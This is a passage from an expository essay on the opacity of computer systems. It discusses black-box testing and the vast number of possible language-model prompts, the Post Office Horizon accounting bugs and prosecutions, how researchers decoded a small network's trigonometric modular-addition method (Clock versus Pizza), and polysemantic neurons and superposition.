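The procedure resembles neural-network training, which also sets numbers automatically. But each of Wiener's numbers is the strength of one known operation, whereas a network's parameters usually have no such individual meaning. Model auditors now use "white-box access" to mean being allowed to inspect a model's parameters and activations. A trained network can be a white box in that sense but not in Wiener's, because nobody drew up a structural plan for how its parameters would produce the wanted outputs.

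The concept of a black box changed as different fields adopted it. Petrick (2020), in *Building the Black Box*, traces it through the writings of cyberneticians in the 1950s and 1960s, who borrowed it from electronic engineers. It began as an unnamed idea about inputs and outputs, was then used for digital representations of the human brain, and later led to white boxes that might replicate black ones. Petrick attributes this variety to the range of sciences and aims grouped under cybernetics.

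Glanville, in *Darkening the Black Box*, instead traces the idea to a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, and credits Ashby with making it prominent in cybernetics. Glanville cites no passage from Maxwell, and Ashby himself wrote that the black-box problem arose in electrical engineering.

### What a tester cannot learn from outside

An experimenter cannot determine exactly what is inside the box from tests alone, however many they run. The resistors are an example of this for a box with two terminals. Ashby also cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who showed that an indefinitely large number of networks of relays (electrically operated switches) can produce any given behaviour. Ashby wrote that a complete table of inputs and outputs identifies a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", meaning that it fixes the pattern of responses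 but not the machinery that produces them.

For many purposes that is enough. A circuit designer who uses a transistor only needs to know how it behaves at its terminals. The interior matters to someone who wants to repair the machine, modify it or find out what method it uses. Two neural networks, for example, can give the same answers by different methods.

Usually a tester cannot complete the table. In one exercise, Ashby asks for the least number of steps needed to study a machine with m inputs and n outputs completely. Every pairing of an input with an output has to occur at least once, so the study takes at least m × n steps, which is 8 in his example. The small network that checks whether a and b differ is an exception, because it has only four permitted inputs and a tester can try them all in a minute.

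A language model, which takes in a piece of text and continues it, is another matter. The text that a user sends is the prompt, and the model receives it as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. There are 50,000 choices for each of the 100 places, so the number of possible prompts is

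50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 8 × 10^469,

or roughly 10^470. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. If every one of them had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would by now have covered about one prompt in 10^360.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no user would type, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. If only two tokens made sense at each place, there would be about 10^30 prompts, and testing them at a million a second would take 40 million billion years. Many models also generate words partly at random, so running each prompt once would not be enough.

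A language model is easier to test than Ashby's box in one respect. As long as its parameters stay fixed, a tester can start afresh with any prompt as often as needed. No state is inaccessible, but the tester doesn't have time to try them all.

Testers can still learn a lot from a sample. If they draw 10,000 prompts at random from those that users send and find no bad answers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts produce one. But this estimate covers only prompts drawn in the same way. A sample of 10,000 could easily miss a fault that appears only when a prompt contains one particular phrase, and auditors of language models have to consider such faults. Glanville makes the general point that a box that has behaved consistently so far may not continue to.

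A resistor can be tested at infinitely many voltages, but an engineer needs to measure the current at only one of them. The current through an ordinary resistor is proportional to the voltage, so the engineer can calculate the rest. In Ashby's terms, knowing this proportionality is borrowed knowledge. Nobody has a comparable law for language models that would let a tester infer the answer to one prompt from the answer to another.

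Hand-written programs also have too many inputs to test. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers, a standard size in modern computers, has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. Programmers can trust it without trying them all, because they can read the code and reason about every pair at once. Anyone who knows Python can look at `1 if a != b else 0` and say what it will output for two numbers nobody has tried. This is much harder with a program of a million lines, and impossible for someone who isn't allowed to see the code.

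## Horizon accounting software: opacity in a hand-written program

Programmers wrote Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, by hand, but it was still opaque to the people who used it. The program was very large and they had no access to its code, so its wrong figures were hard to challenge. For some fifteen years, British courts convicted people based on its figures.

### What Horizon did

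Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office. They kept their accounts on paper until late 1999, when the Post Office began to install Horizon. According to the High Court judge Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Horizon grew out of a failed project, started by the computer company ICL, to pay welfare benefits by card. ICL's owner, Fujitsu, went on to run Horizon.

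Horizon recorded sales at the counter and kept each branch's accounts. Its arithmetic was mostly addition and subtraction, following the rules of double-entry bookkeeping. When a customer buys a book of stamps for £8.40, the branch's cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock of stamps goes down by £8.40, so the total stays the same. If the total changes, the books contain a mistake.

The difficulty was Horizon's scale. It handled about six million transactions a day across many thousands of branches. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, estimated that it had taken many thousands of man-years to develop and test, and that its documentation ran to more than 100,000 documents. In 2010 Horizon Online replaced the original system, now known as Legacy Horizon.

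### From a shortfall to a conviction

At the end of an accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and typed in the total. If the count came to £11,000 and Horizon's figure was £12,000, the branch had a shortfall of £1,000. Theft, a miscounted bundle of notes or a fault in the program could have caused it. The Post Office demanded the missing money from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted for theft. Sub-postmasters who signed accounts they knew to be wrong so they could keep trading risked a charge of false accounting.

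Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. The report puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at about 1,000, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives 1,000 as the number prosecuted, of whom 50 to 60 were not convicted, and reports that 236 people went to prison. Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

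He also found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Legacy Horizon could make errors, and that others knew of bugs in Horizon Online. The rest of his report, which may assign blame, was still to come in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). By 30 September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most of these claimants were never prosecuted.

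### How £88.77 disappeared at Little Thurrock

In 2019, Fraser ruled on Horizon's defects in a case that Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters had brought against the Post Office. The first defect on his list is the "Receipts and Payments Mismatch" bug of 2010. Jenkins (2011), a Fujitsu engineer, reconstructed the bug's effect at one branch, Little Thurrock, screen by screen in *Receipts and Payments Mismatch*. The Post Office had asked for an account it could show to senior managers and, if necessary, the press.

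On 23 September 2010 somebody at the branch was balancing the cash for its cash machine:

1. Horizon calculated that there should be £12,541.23. The user declared £12,630.00, so the screen showed a surplus of £88.77.
2. The user printed a trial balance and pressed "Roll Over" to close the period.
3. The next screen offered a new balance period or a new trading period, which is longer. The user chose the trading period by mistake, three weeks early.
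4. A message gave the user a choice. "Continue" would move the £88.77 to "local suspense", a holding account for unexplained differences, and "Cancel" would stop the rollover. The user pressed "Cancel".
5. The program set the £88.77 to zero in the terminal's memory but made no second entry to balance the change.
6. The user pressed "Roll Over" again and this time chose the balance period. Horizon printed a final balance and reported that the rollover had succeeded.

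Horizon counts the cash still in hand on the payments side, so the two sides should match. Step 5 broke the match:

| | Before "Cancel" | After "Cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Total receipts | £21,541.23 | £21,541.23 |
| Paid out by the cash machine | £9,000.00 | £9,000.00 |
| Cash in hand | £12,630.00 | £12,630.00 |
| Surplus, subtracted | £88.77 | £0.00 |
| Total payments | £21,541.23 | £21,630.00 |

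A second trial balance would have triggered a warning, but the user didn't print one. The final balance came without a warning because the designers assumed that anyone who reached it had already seen a warning. Jenkins remarks that this bug proves the assumption wrong.

Here the sub-postmaster lost a surplus of £88.77 and would never learn that the money could be taken out of the till. At other branches the missing figure might be a shortfall, which would disappear from the branch's screen but remain in the Post Office's central accounts. The Post Office told the court that the bug required an unusual sequence of events. Fraser disagreed, because some users who saw a discrepancy on the screen were bound to press "Cancel".

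### How Fujitsu found and fixed it

A sub-postmaster with a discrepancy of £109 phoned for help on 13 September 2010, and Fujitsu opened a fault record three days later. The caller could report only the £109, because nothing on the screen showed that receipts and payments no longer matched. Jenkins later wrote that Fujitsu's monitoring had found the problem without a customer's call, but Fraser read the fault record and found that it began with the call. The mismatch left an error code in the system's logs, and staff were supposed to open a record each time such a code appeared. Jenkins's own note of 29 September 2010 also undermines his later account, because in it he wrote that he did not believe they had done so.

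Once developers could reproduce the fault, they fixed it quickly. An entry of 24 September lists one file to change, `RolloverStockUnitBLO.pdl`, which is named after the operation that had gone wrong. A "stock unit" is a separately balanced holding of cash and stock, such as the one for the cash machine. The fix had passed its tests by 14 October. Fujitsu treated the file as "reference data", but Fraser held that it was part of the software and that the fault was a software defect.

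The fix prevented new cases but didn't repair the accounts already affected. Engineers searched for the error code and eventually identified 62 branches, two of which the bug had affected twice. *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes* records a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff about what to do with these accounts. Fujitsu could write a correction directly into a branch's books, but this might raise questions about "tampering". The group preferred to refund or recover the money through normal processes. According to the notes, this was also risky because it might show branches that Horizon could lose data.

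The staff at the meeting had not yet told the affected branches. They listed a possible effect on "ongoing legal cases" in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's data. A copy of Jenkins's note in the same file has a print date of 8 October 2010. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey who blamed Horizon for her shortfall, went on trial in Guildford three days later. Her lawyers did not have the note. The jury convicted her of theft, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021. This bug can't have caused her losses, which came before Horizon Online, but the note would have given her lawyers a documented case of Horizon losing a figure.

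### What the fault records revealed

Fujitsu kept records of individual faults, called Peaks, and a Known Error Log, which described recurring problems for its support staff. The litigation gave two experts access to these records, Worden for the Post Office and Jason Coyne for the sub-postmasters. They drew up a table of 29 alleged bugs, errors and defects. In a joint statement, they said there was strong evidence of a lasting discrepancy in branch accounts for "between 12 and 29" of them.

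Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) covers all 29. Many affected branch accounts, and some lasted for years. Several had no effect on accounts, and one came from communication failures outside Horizon. The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, came from software that Fujitsu had bought from another company. Failures to copy data between terminals could make a cash transfer count twice. Fraser dates its effects from 2000 to 2010. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee, Anne Chambers, wrote in an email that the underlying problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the sub-postmasters.

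The Dalmellington bug went unrecognised for five years. In 2015 a sub-postmaster tried to transfer £8,000 to an outreach branch, a part-time service in a place such as a village hall. A script that logged the user out had failed to shut down an earlier script properly, so the transfer screen stayed open and each further press of "Enter" recorded the transfer again. The user pressed it three more times, and Horizon recorded £32,000. Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 possible cases since 2010. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them one by one, without noticing their common cause. Fraser notes that the result looked exactly like a user's mistake to an outsider.

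Another fault shows how quickly engineers could find a cause once someone reported the problem. Horizon failed to delete some temporary records at the end of 2010, and a year later it reused the old figures. One branch showed a false loss of £9,799.88. Nobody reported the problem to Fujitsu at the time. When it recurred the following year, a branch reported it on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu had found the cause by 28 February.

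Coyne himself accepted under cross-examination that Horizon, as it stood in 2019, was "relatively robust". Such a system can still pose a serious risk to individual users. At six million transactions a day, an error rate of one in a million would mean six errors a day. A court trying a sub-postmaster needs to know whether errors affected that person's branch, which it can't determine from a low overall error rate.

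### Secrecy, the law and size

A sub-postmaster who suspected Horizon was at fault had only a screen and some printouts, while Fujitsu had the Peaks, the error log and the code. In Burrell's terms, this was opacity through secrecy. Pamela Stubbs disputed her shortfalls and never saw the result of any investigation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* includes Fraser's comment that, as far as he could tell, the "investigation" in her case amounted to Fujitsu's assurance that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

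The law of evidence made this worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. In the Horizon cases, most of that evidence was in records the defendants had never seen.

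This presumption made Horizon's figures harder to contest without making the program harder to understand. It would have applied equally to a trained model or to a hundred-line program that any juror could read.

Horizon's size was a bigger obstacle for Fujitsu than for the accused sub-postmasters. Fujitsu's engineers could read their own records, but for five years they did not connect the Dalmellington incidents, which were scattered among billions of transactions. Size only partly explains this, because staff who corrected each case as a user's error had no reason to look for a bug. For a sub-postmaster in court, the more immediate obstacle was lack of access to the records. Once the experts had them, they could establish what had gone wrong in many of the disputed cases, even though the system was just as large.

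### Programs that outgrow their authors

The idea that people can lose track of a program they wrote is much older than Horizon. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". He argued that teams write large systems over many years and patch them as problems turn up. By the time a system is in use, most of the original programmers have moved on, and no single person or small team can still understand it. He compared such a program to a network of law courts that pass evidence and verdicts to one another. Each court follows its own rules, but a programmer cannot know what path a case will take through them. The Dalmellington bug fits this description well, since it arose when one script left unfinished work for another.

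Worden, who had worked for several large banks, thought Horizon was probably no more complex than their systems. He said parts of those systems are so old and so poorly remembered that "nobody dares touch" them.

Weizenbaum made an exception for programs based on a well-understood theory, such as those that steer spacecraft. When one of these goes wrong, people can see that it has departed from the theory and use the theory to find out why. Double-entry bookkeeping provided such a theory for Horizon's accounts. Anyone who saw receipts of £21,541.23 next to payments of £21,630.00 could tell, without reading any code, that something was wrong.

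Humphreys had a different problem in mind when he called computer simulations opaque in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). With a traditional scientific model, a researcher can divide the route from input to output into steps and check that each is acceptable. A simulation runs through too many steps, too quickly, for anyone to do this.

Nobody could follow all of Horizon's daily transactions either, but they were largely separate, so Jenkins could replay six steps from one branch on one morning. In a climate simulation, each step depends on the results of earlier steps across the whole globe, so a small extract would explain much less. Long computations can therefore differ in how opaque they are, even when people wrote all the code.

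### Comparing a defect with its purpose

Horizon is evidence against a sharp contrast between written programs and trained models. Amodei's game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but nobody programmed Horizon to lose £88.77. The people who wrote its instructions did not foresee how those instructions would behave together, and their successors started looking for the cause only after a branch phoned.

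Even so, this kind of investigation has no obvious equivalent for a large neural network. A "Cancel" button is meant to abandon an operation and leave things as they were, but the instructions behind this one cleared a figure. Engineers could identify the defect by comparing what the instructions did with what they were for. They could also explain the missing warning, which they traced to a mistaken assumption about what users would already have seen.

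The parts of the small network that checks whether a and b differ had no such purposes. When its last weight is wrongly set to −1, changing that weight to −2 repairs the network, but so does keeping it at −1 and doubling the three parameters that produce h2. Programmers can often repair a bug in several ways too, but they can usually identify the instruction that doesn't do what it was written to do. If training had produced the −1, nobody would have given that weight a purpose. The training procedure could have worked exactly as designed and still produced a network that gave wrong answers.

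Hand-written code has this advantage only while somebody can still find out what its parts were for. In a system that people have patched for forty years, it may be impossible to find out who wrote an instruction or why, as Weizenbaum argued. The advantage also did not help sub-postmasters who could see neither the code nor the fault records.

Written programs can also be opaque, so only part of Amodei's contrast with trained models holds. People with access to a written program can usually look for what a part was meant to do as well as what it does. The developers of a trained model know what outputs they wanted, so they can recognise a wrong one. But they never decided what each parameter should contribute, so anyone who wants to know what a part of the network does has to work it out after training.

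## A small network whose learned method was worked out

Researchers have worked out what the parts of a few small trained networks do. The best-known of these networks adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on this task, studied its parameters and found that it used trigonometry, which nobody had programmed into it.

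### The network and its training

Taking remainders works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because a clock drops every full 12 hours. The network's arithmetic uses 113 hours instead of 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it has only one layer. It receives a, b and an equals sign, and processes them as follows:

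1. A table, the embedding, replaces each number with a list of 128 parameters.
2. An attention layer computes how much weight to give a and b, multiplies their lists by those weights and adds up the results.
3. A row of 512 neurons processes the total, using the function max(0, z).
4. An output layer gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the highest score wins.

These parts have about 227,000 parameters in total. The embedding starts out random, and the network receives each number only as a label, so at first it has no information that 5 comes after 4.

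The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Memorised answers could not have helped with unseen pairs, so the network must have learned some general method.

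### Adding numbers as angles

The method treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30° further round the dial, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding these gives 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The method doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

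```
cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y - sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y
```

For 210° and 240°, the first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43, or 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75, or 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°.

The network then scores each candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum. On the 12-hour clock the score is cos(30°(15 − c)). The right answer, c = 3, scores cos(360°), which is 1. This is only 0.13 higher than the score for c = 4, which is cos(330°), or 0.87.

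The network widens the gap by adding a second score, computed at a different frequency. Suppose neighbouring hours are now 150° apart on the dial instead of 30°. The second score is then cos(150°(15 − c)).

| Candidate c | cos(30°(15 − c)) | cos(150°(15 − c)) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
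| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Both frequencies give the right answer the maximum score, but they give higher scores to different wrong answers. The total for c = 4 falls to 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, each a full point below the right answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn from the next. Eight such steps fall just short of a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one about 1.4.

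The gap matters because the network's sines and cosines are only approximate, and a small error could reverse a lead of 0.002. Training also directly favors a wide gap, because it converts the scores into probabilities and minimizes an error that keeps falling as the right answer's score rises further above the others.

### Testing the explanation

To look for the method, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves of different frequencies. A clock with 113 hours allows 56 frequencies. Only six were strong in the network's embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. A table of unrelated numbers would have contained some of every frequency.

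Nanda and colleagues also saw the formula for the cosine of a sum in the network's activations. The formula is one product minus another, with equal coefficients. For frequency 14, they found that the neurons together computed 44.6 times the first product minus 43.6 times the second. They then used the five cosine waves to approximate the network's scores for every pair of inputs and every possible answer, about 1.4 million scores. By adjusting only the strength of each wave, they accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores.

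The researchers also altered the network to test whether it depends on these waves, which a good fit doesn't prove. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the network's accuracy did not change. They then removed everything the neurons contributed to the output through the five frequencies. The network's error rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the error of about 4.7 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

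When the researchers kept only the five frequencies and removed everything else, the error halved. The other signals had apparently been noise, some of it left over from memorising. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, also did worse than chance without their main frequencies and improved when everything else was removed. These experiments are the best evidence for the explanation, because a description that merely resembled the network's calculation would be unlikely to predict both results.

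The researchers found versions of the method in two-layer networks and in networks trained on clocks of 53 and 109 hours. Other groups have since found the circular arrangement of numbers too. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies from 2022 to 2025, including this one, that report the arrangement, and calls it a robust regularity.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks trained on the same task do not always use the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. One, a standard one-layer transformer, used the method described above, which they call the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention layer so that it always gave a and b equal weight. That network also arranged the numbers in a circle, but combined them differently.

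The second network found the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and the point halfway between them is near the rim, towards 7:30. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is near the rim, towards 1:30. For 4 and 11, it is close to the centre, again towards 1:30. All three points are on one straight line through the centre, as are the halfway points of nearly all other pairs that add up to 3. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest one. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name.

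Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble adding two numbers that are opposite each other on the dial. The point halfway between them is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't identify the answer. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both lead to the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but numbers that are nearly opposite cause a similar problem.

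Several frequencies help the Pizza network for a second reason, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got every sum right.

The methods also need different operations. The Clock multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which an attention layer can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Zhong and colleagues varied how much freedom the attention layer had and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as that freedom increased. Wider networks switched only at higher levels of freedom.

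Both full networks answered every sum correctly, so no one could have told them apart from their answers alone, just as no one can tell Cauer's equivalent circuits apart by measuring at their terminals. But the scores behind the answers differed. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

With one circle left, the Pizza network failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the formula implied. A tester who knows the formula can therefore predict, without trying them, which sums such a network will get wrong.

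But Zhong and colleagues could not explain every network they trained. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves. These networks could also add, but the researchers left how they did it to future work.

### One method or several?

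Later researchers have disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with fixed attention and networks with normal attention use the same algorithm. They treated all the neurons that share a representation as one group and compared the shapes these groups form across hundreds of networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single underlying algorithm.

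Part of this disagreement is about how finely to distinguish methods. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Two researchers can agree on every activation and still disagree on whether they are looking at two algorithms or two versions of one. The choice depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network gets wrong needs the distinction between Clock and Pizza, even if a more general description covers both.

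*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalises the trigonometric method to other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list.

When researchers applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that multiply, they found a mix of all frequencies and suspected that these networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mix to the choice of transform. Under a transform suited to multiplication, a one-layer transformer trained to multiply on a clock with 113 positions showed only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups.

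That network turns multiplication into addition. A clock with 7 hours shows how, because the powers of 3 on it run through every number except 0:

| Power | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If only remainders after division by 7 count, 6 equals 3³ and 5 equals 3⁵, so adding the exponents gives 6 × 5 = 3⁸. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁸ equals 3², which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 30 also leaves a remainder of 2. Adding the exponents is clock addition again, this time with six hours, so a network can do it with angles.

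Such a network can therefore look unreadable because of how a researcher chose to analyse it, so it is risky to conclude from a failed analysis that a network has no intelligible method. However, the researchers who tried the right transform knew enough algebra to look for one, and most tasks that people give to large models have no mathematical theory to guide the search.

### How a method can exist that nobody wrote

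The people who built the addition network wrote a training program that lowered the error on a set of examples. Many parameter settings give a low error on those examples. Some store the answers one by one, and others compute them in a way that also works for new pairs. The program contained no instruction to use angles, but part of it favoured general methods over memorising.

This was weight decay, a common addition to the training loop that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if it reduces the error enough. Nanda and colleagues speculate that a network needs more and larger parameters to memorise more pairs, while the trigonometric method needs the same number and size of parameters however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, memorising would then take more and larger parameters than the trigonometric method. When they trained the network without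 weight decay or anything similar, it never learned to add unseen pairs.

They also tracked the change during training by removing the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage and measuring the error on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network improved on these pairs even without the frequencies, because it was memorising the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes it still failed on unseen pairs, but removing the frequencies raised the error more and more, so the network was already gradually learning the method that relied on them. After that, weight decay removed most of the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

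The researchers could track the five frequencies only because they had already found them in the finished network. The four networks trained from other random starting values learned other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. They also made the jump at different times, and the researchers could not predict when a jump would come. With a clock of 53 hours, the network did not generalise until the researchers made weight decay five times stronger, while with 401 hours it generalised at once.

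None of this was due to secrecy or obscure code. Duede and Davey (2024) note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine-learning course often have to write the central part of the training procedure, and they conclude that how people train networks is not opaque. But a person can understand every line of the training program and still be unable to say what it will produce, or why it produced one set of parameters rather than another.

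*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* calls this second problem learning opacity: people do not understand how the parameters change during training. It traces the problem to three properties of training:

- **Sensitivity to the starting values.** In one experiment that it cites, two ways of drawing the random starting values led to test errors that differed by as much as 12%.
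- **Feedback.** The change to each parameter depends on the current values of all the others, and affects how they change in turn.
- **Sensitivity to the data.** In another experiment, researchers altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the trained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers can record every parameter at every step of training, so more access would not help. They still cannot predict even roughly what will happen without running the training. The paper argues that the three properties are essential to how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

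That conclusion concerns the training process and does not necessarily apply to the finished network. The philosopher Florian Boge separates the two, and Doboszewski and Elder summarise his distinction as opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. People can now describe in some detail what the addition network learned, which was to represent numbers as angles, using five frequencies and two trigonometric formulas. They can partly explain how it learned this, but nobody can say why training produced the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

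A network's training history, unlike the history of Horizon, contains no designers' assumptions that could help explain the network's parts. Nanda and colleagues had to start from the finished parameters, and once they understood those, they could make sense of the training history.

### What a toy network can settle

The addition network developed its algorithm autonomously during training, and people have still identified it, so training doesn't make a network unreadable in principle. This counts against Duede's earlier claim that it is not possible to know which algorithm a deep neural network implements, "precisely because the algorithm is developed autonomously during training". Duede and Davey are more careful, saying only that it is "in general" not possible to determine a trained network's rules.

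The addition network supports a weaker version of Amodei's contrast with ordinary software. Its builders had full access to a small network that did a trivial job, but they still needed a lot of manual work to find out how it did it, while someone reading `(a + b) % 113` would understand it in a few seconds. Their account of the network is still approximate, and 79 of its 512 neurons do not fit the single-frequency description well.

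Large models lack most of what made this work possible. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute, and existing mathematics could describe it. They could run all 12,769 inputs and check every answer. The network did one job with one mechanism, and most of its neurons dealt with a single frequency, whereas a neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things.

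Larger models are harder to analyze this way. Kimi K3 has about twelve million times as many parameters as the addition network. Nanda and colleagues write that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, and that researchers will probably need to automate the analysis. Their measures of training progress work only for small networks on this one task. According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), fully understanding how transformers and large language models do even modular addition is still a challenge, particularly in theory.

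## Neurons in large networks: how much can be read

The best-known neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as the blog article *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes.

### The cat-car neuron

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes two ways to find out what a neuron in an image model responds to. Researchers can run the model on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. They can also have a computer adjust an image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation.

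In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied single neurons and the connections between them. They could see how the network detected circles from curves, dog heads from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and cars from wheels and windows. They contrasted this with the usual view of neural networks as black boxes, and wrote that they were surprised how approachable the network was at this scale.

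The cat-car neuron made such tracing difficult. If a neuron in a later layer gives it a large positive weight, the weight alone doesn't show whether the later neuron is using it to detect cats or cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, the parameters between them are hard to read too, because each one connects two neurons that both have several meanings.

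Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, now thinks its reading of the neuron was wrong. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that large networks are much easier to read than he and most of his field believed. He disputes superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons.

### Three features on two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "contains a curve" or "is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if each neuron corresponded to one feature. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

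Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Call their activations x and y, allow them to be negative, and treat them as a point on a sheet of paper. Three features, A, B and C, each get a direction on the paper, 120° apart:

| Feature | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the input contains only A, the activations are x = 1 and y = 0. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies x and y by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. This gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for A, 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 for B, and also −0.5 for C. The function max(0, z) then replaces both negative results with 0, leaving only A, at full strength. Likewise, if the input contains only B or only C, the network reads only that feature, at full strength.

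The scheme fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present, their numbers add up to x = 0.5 and y = 0.87, and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. The positive readings match the right two features, but at half their strength. If all three features are present, their numbers cancel out and every reading is 0.

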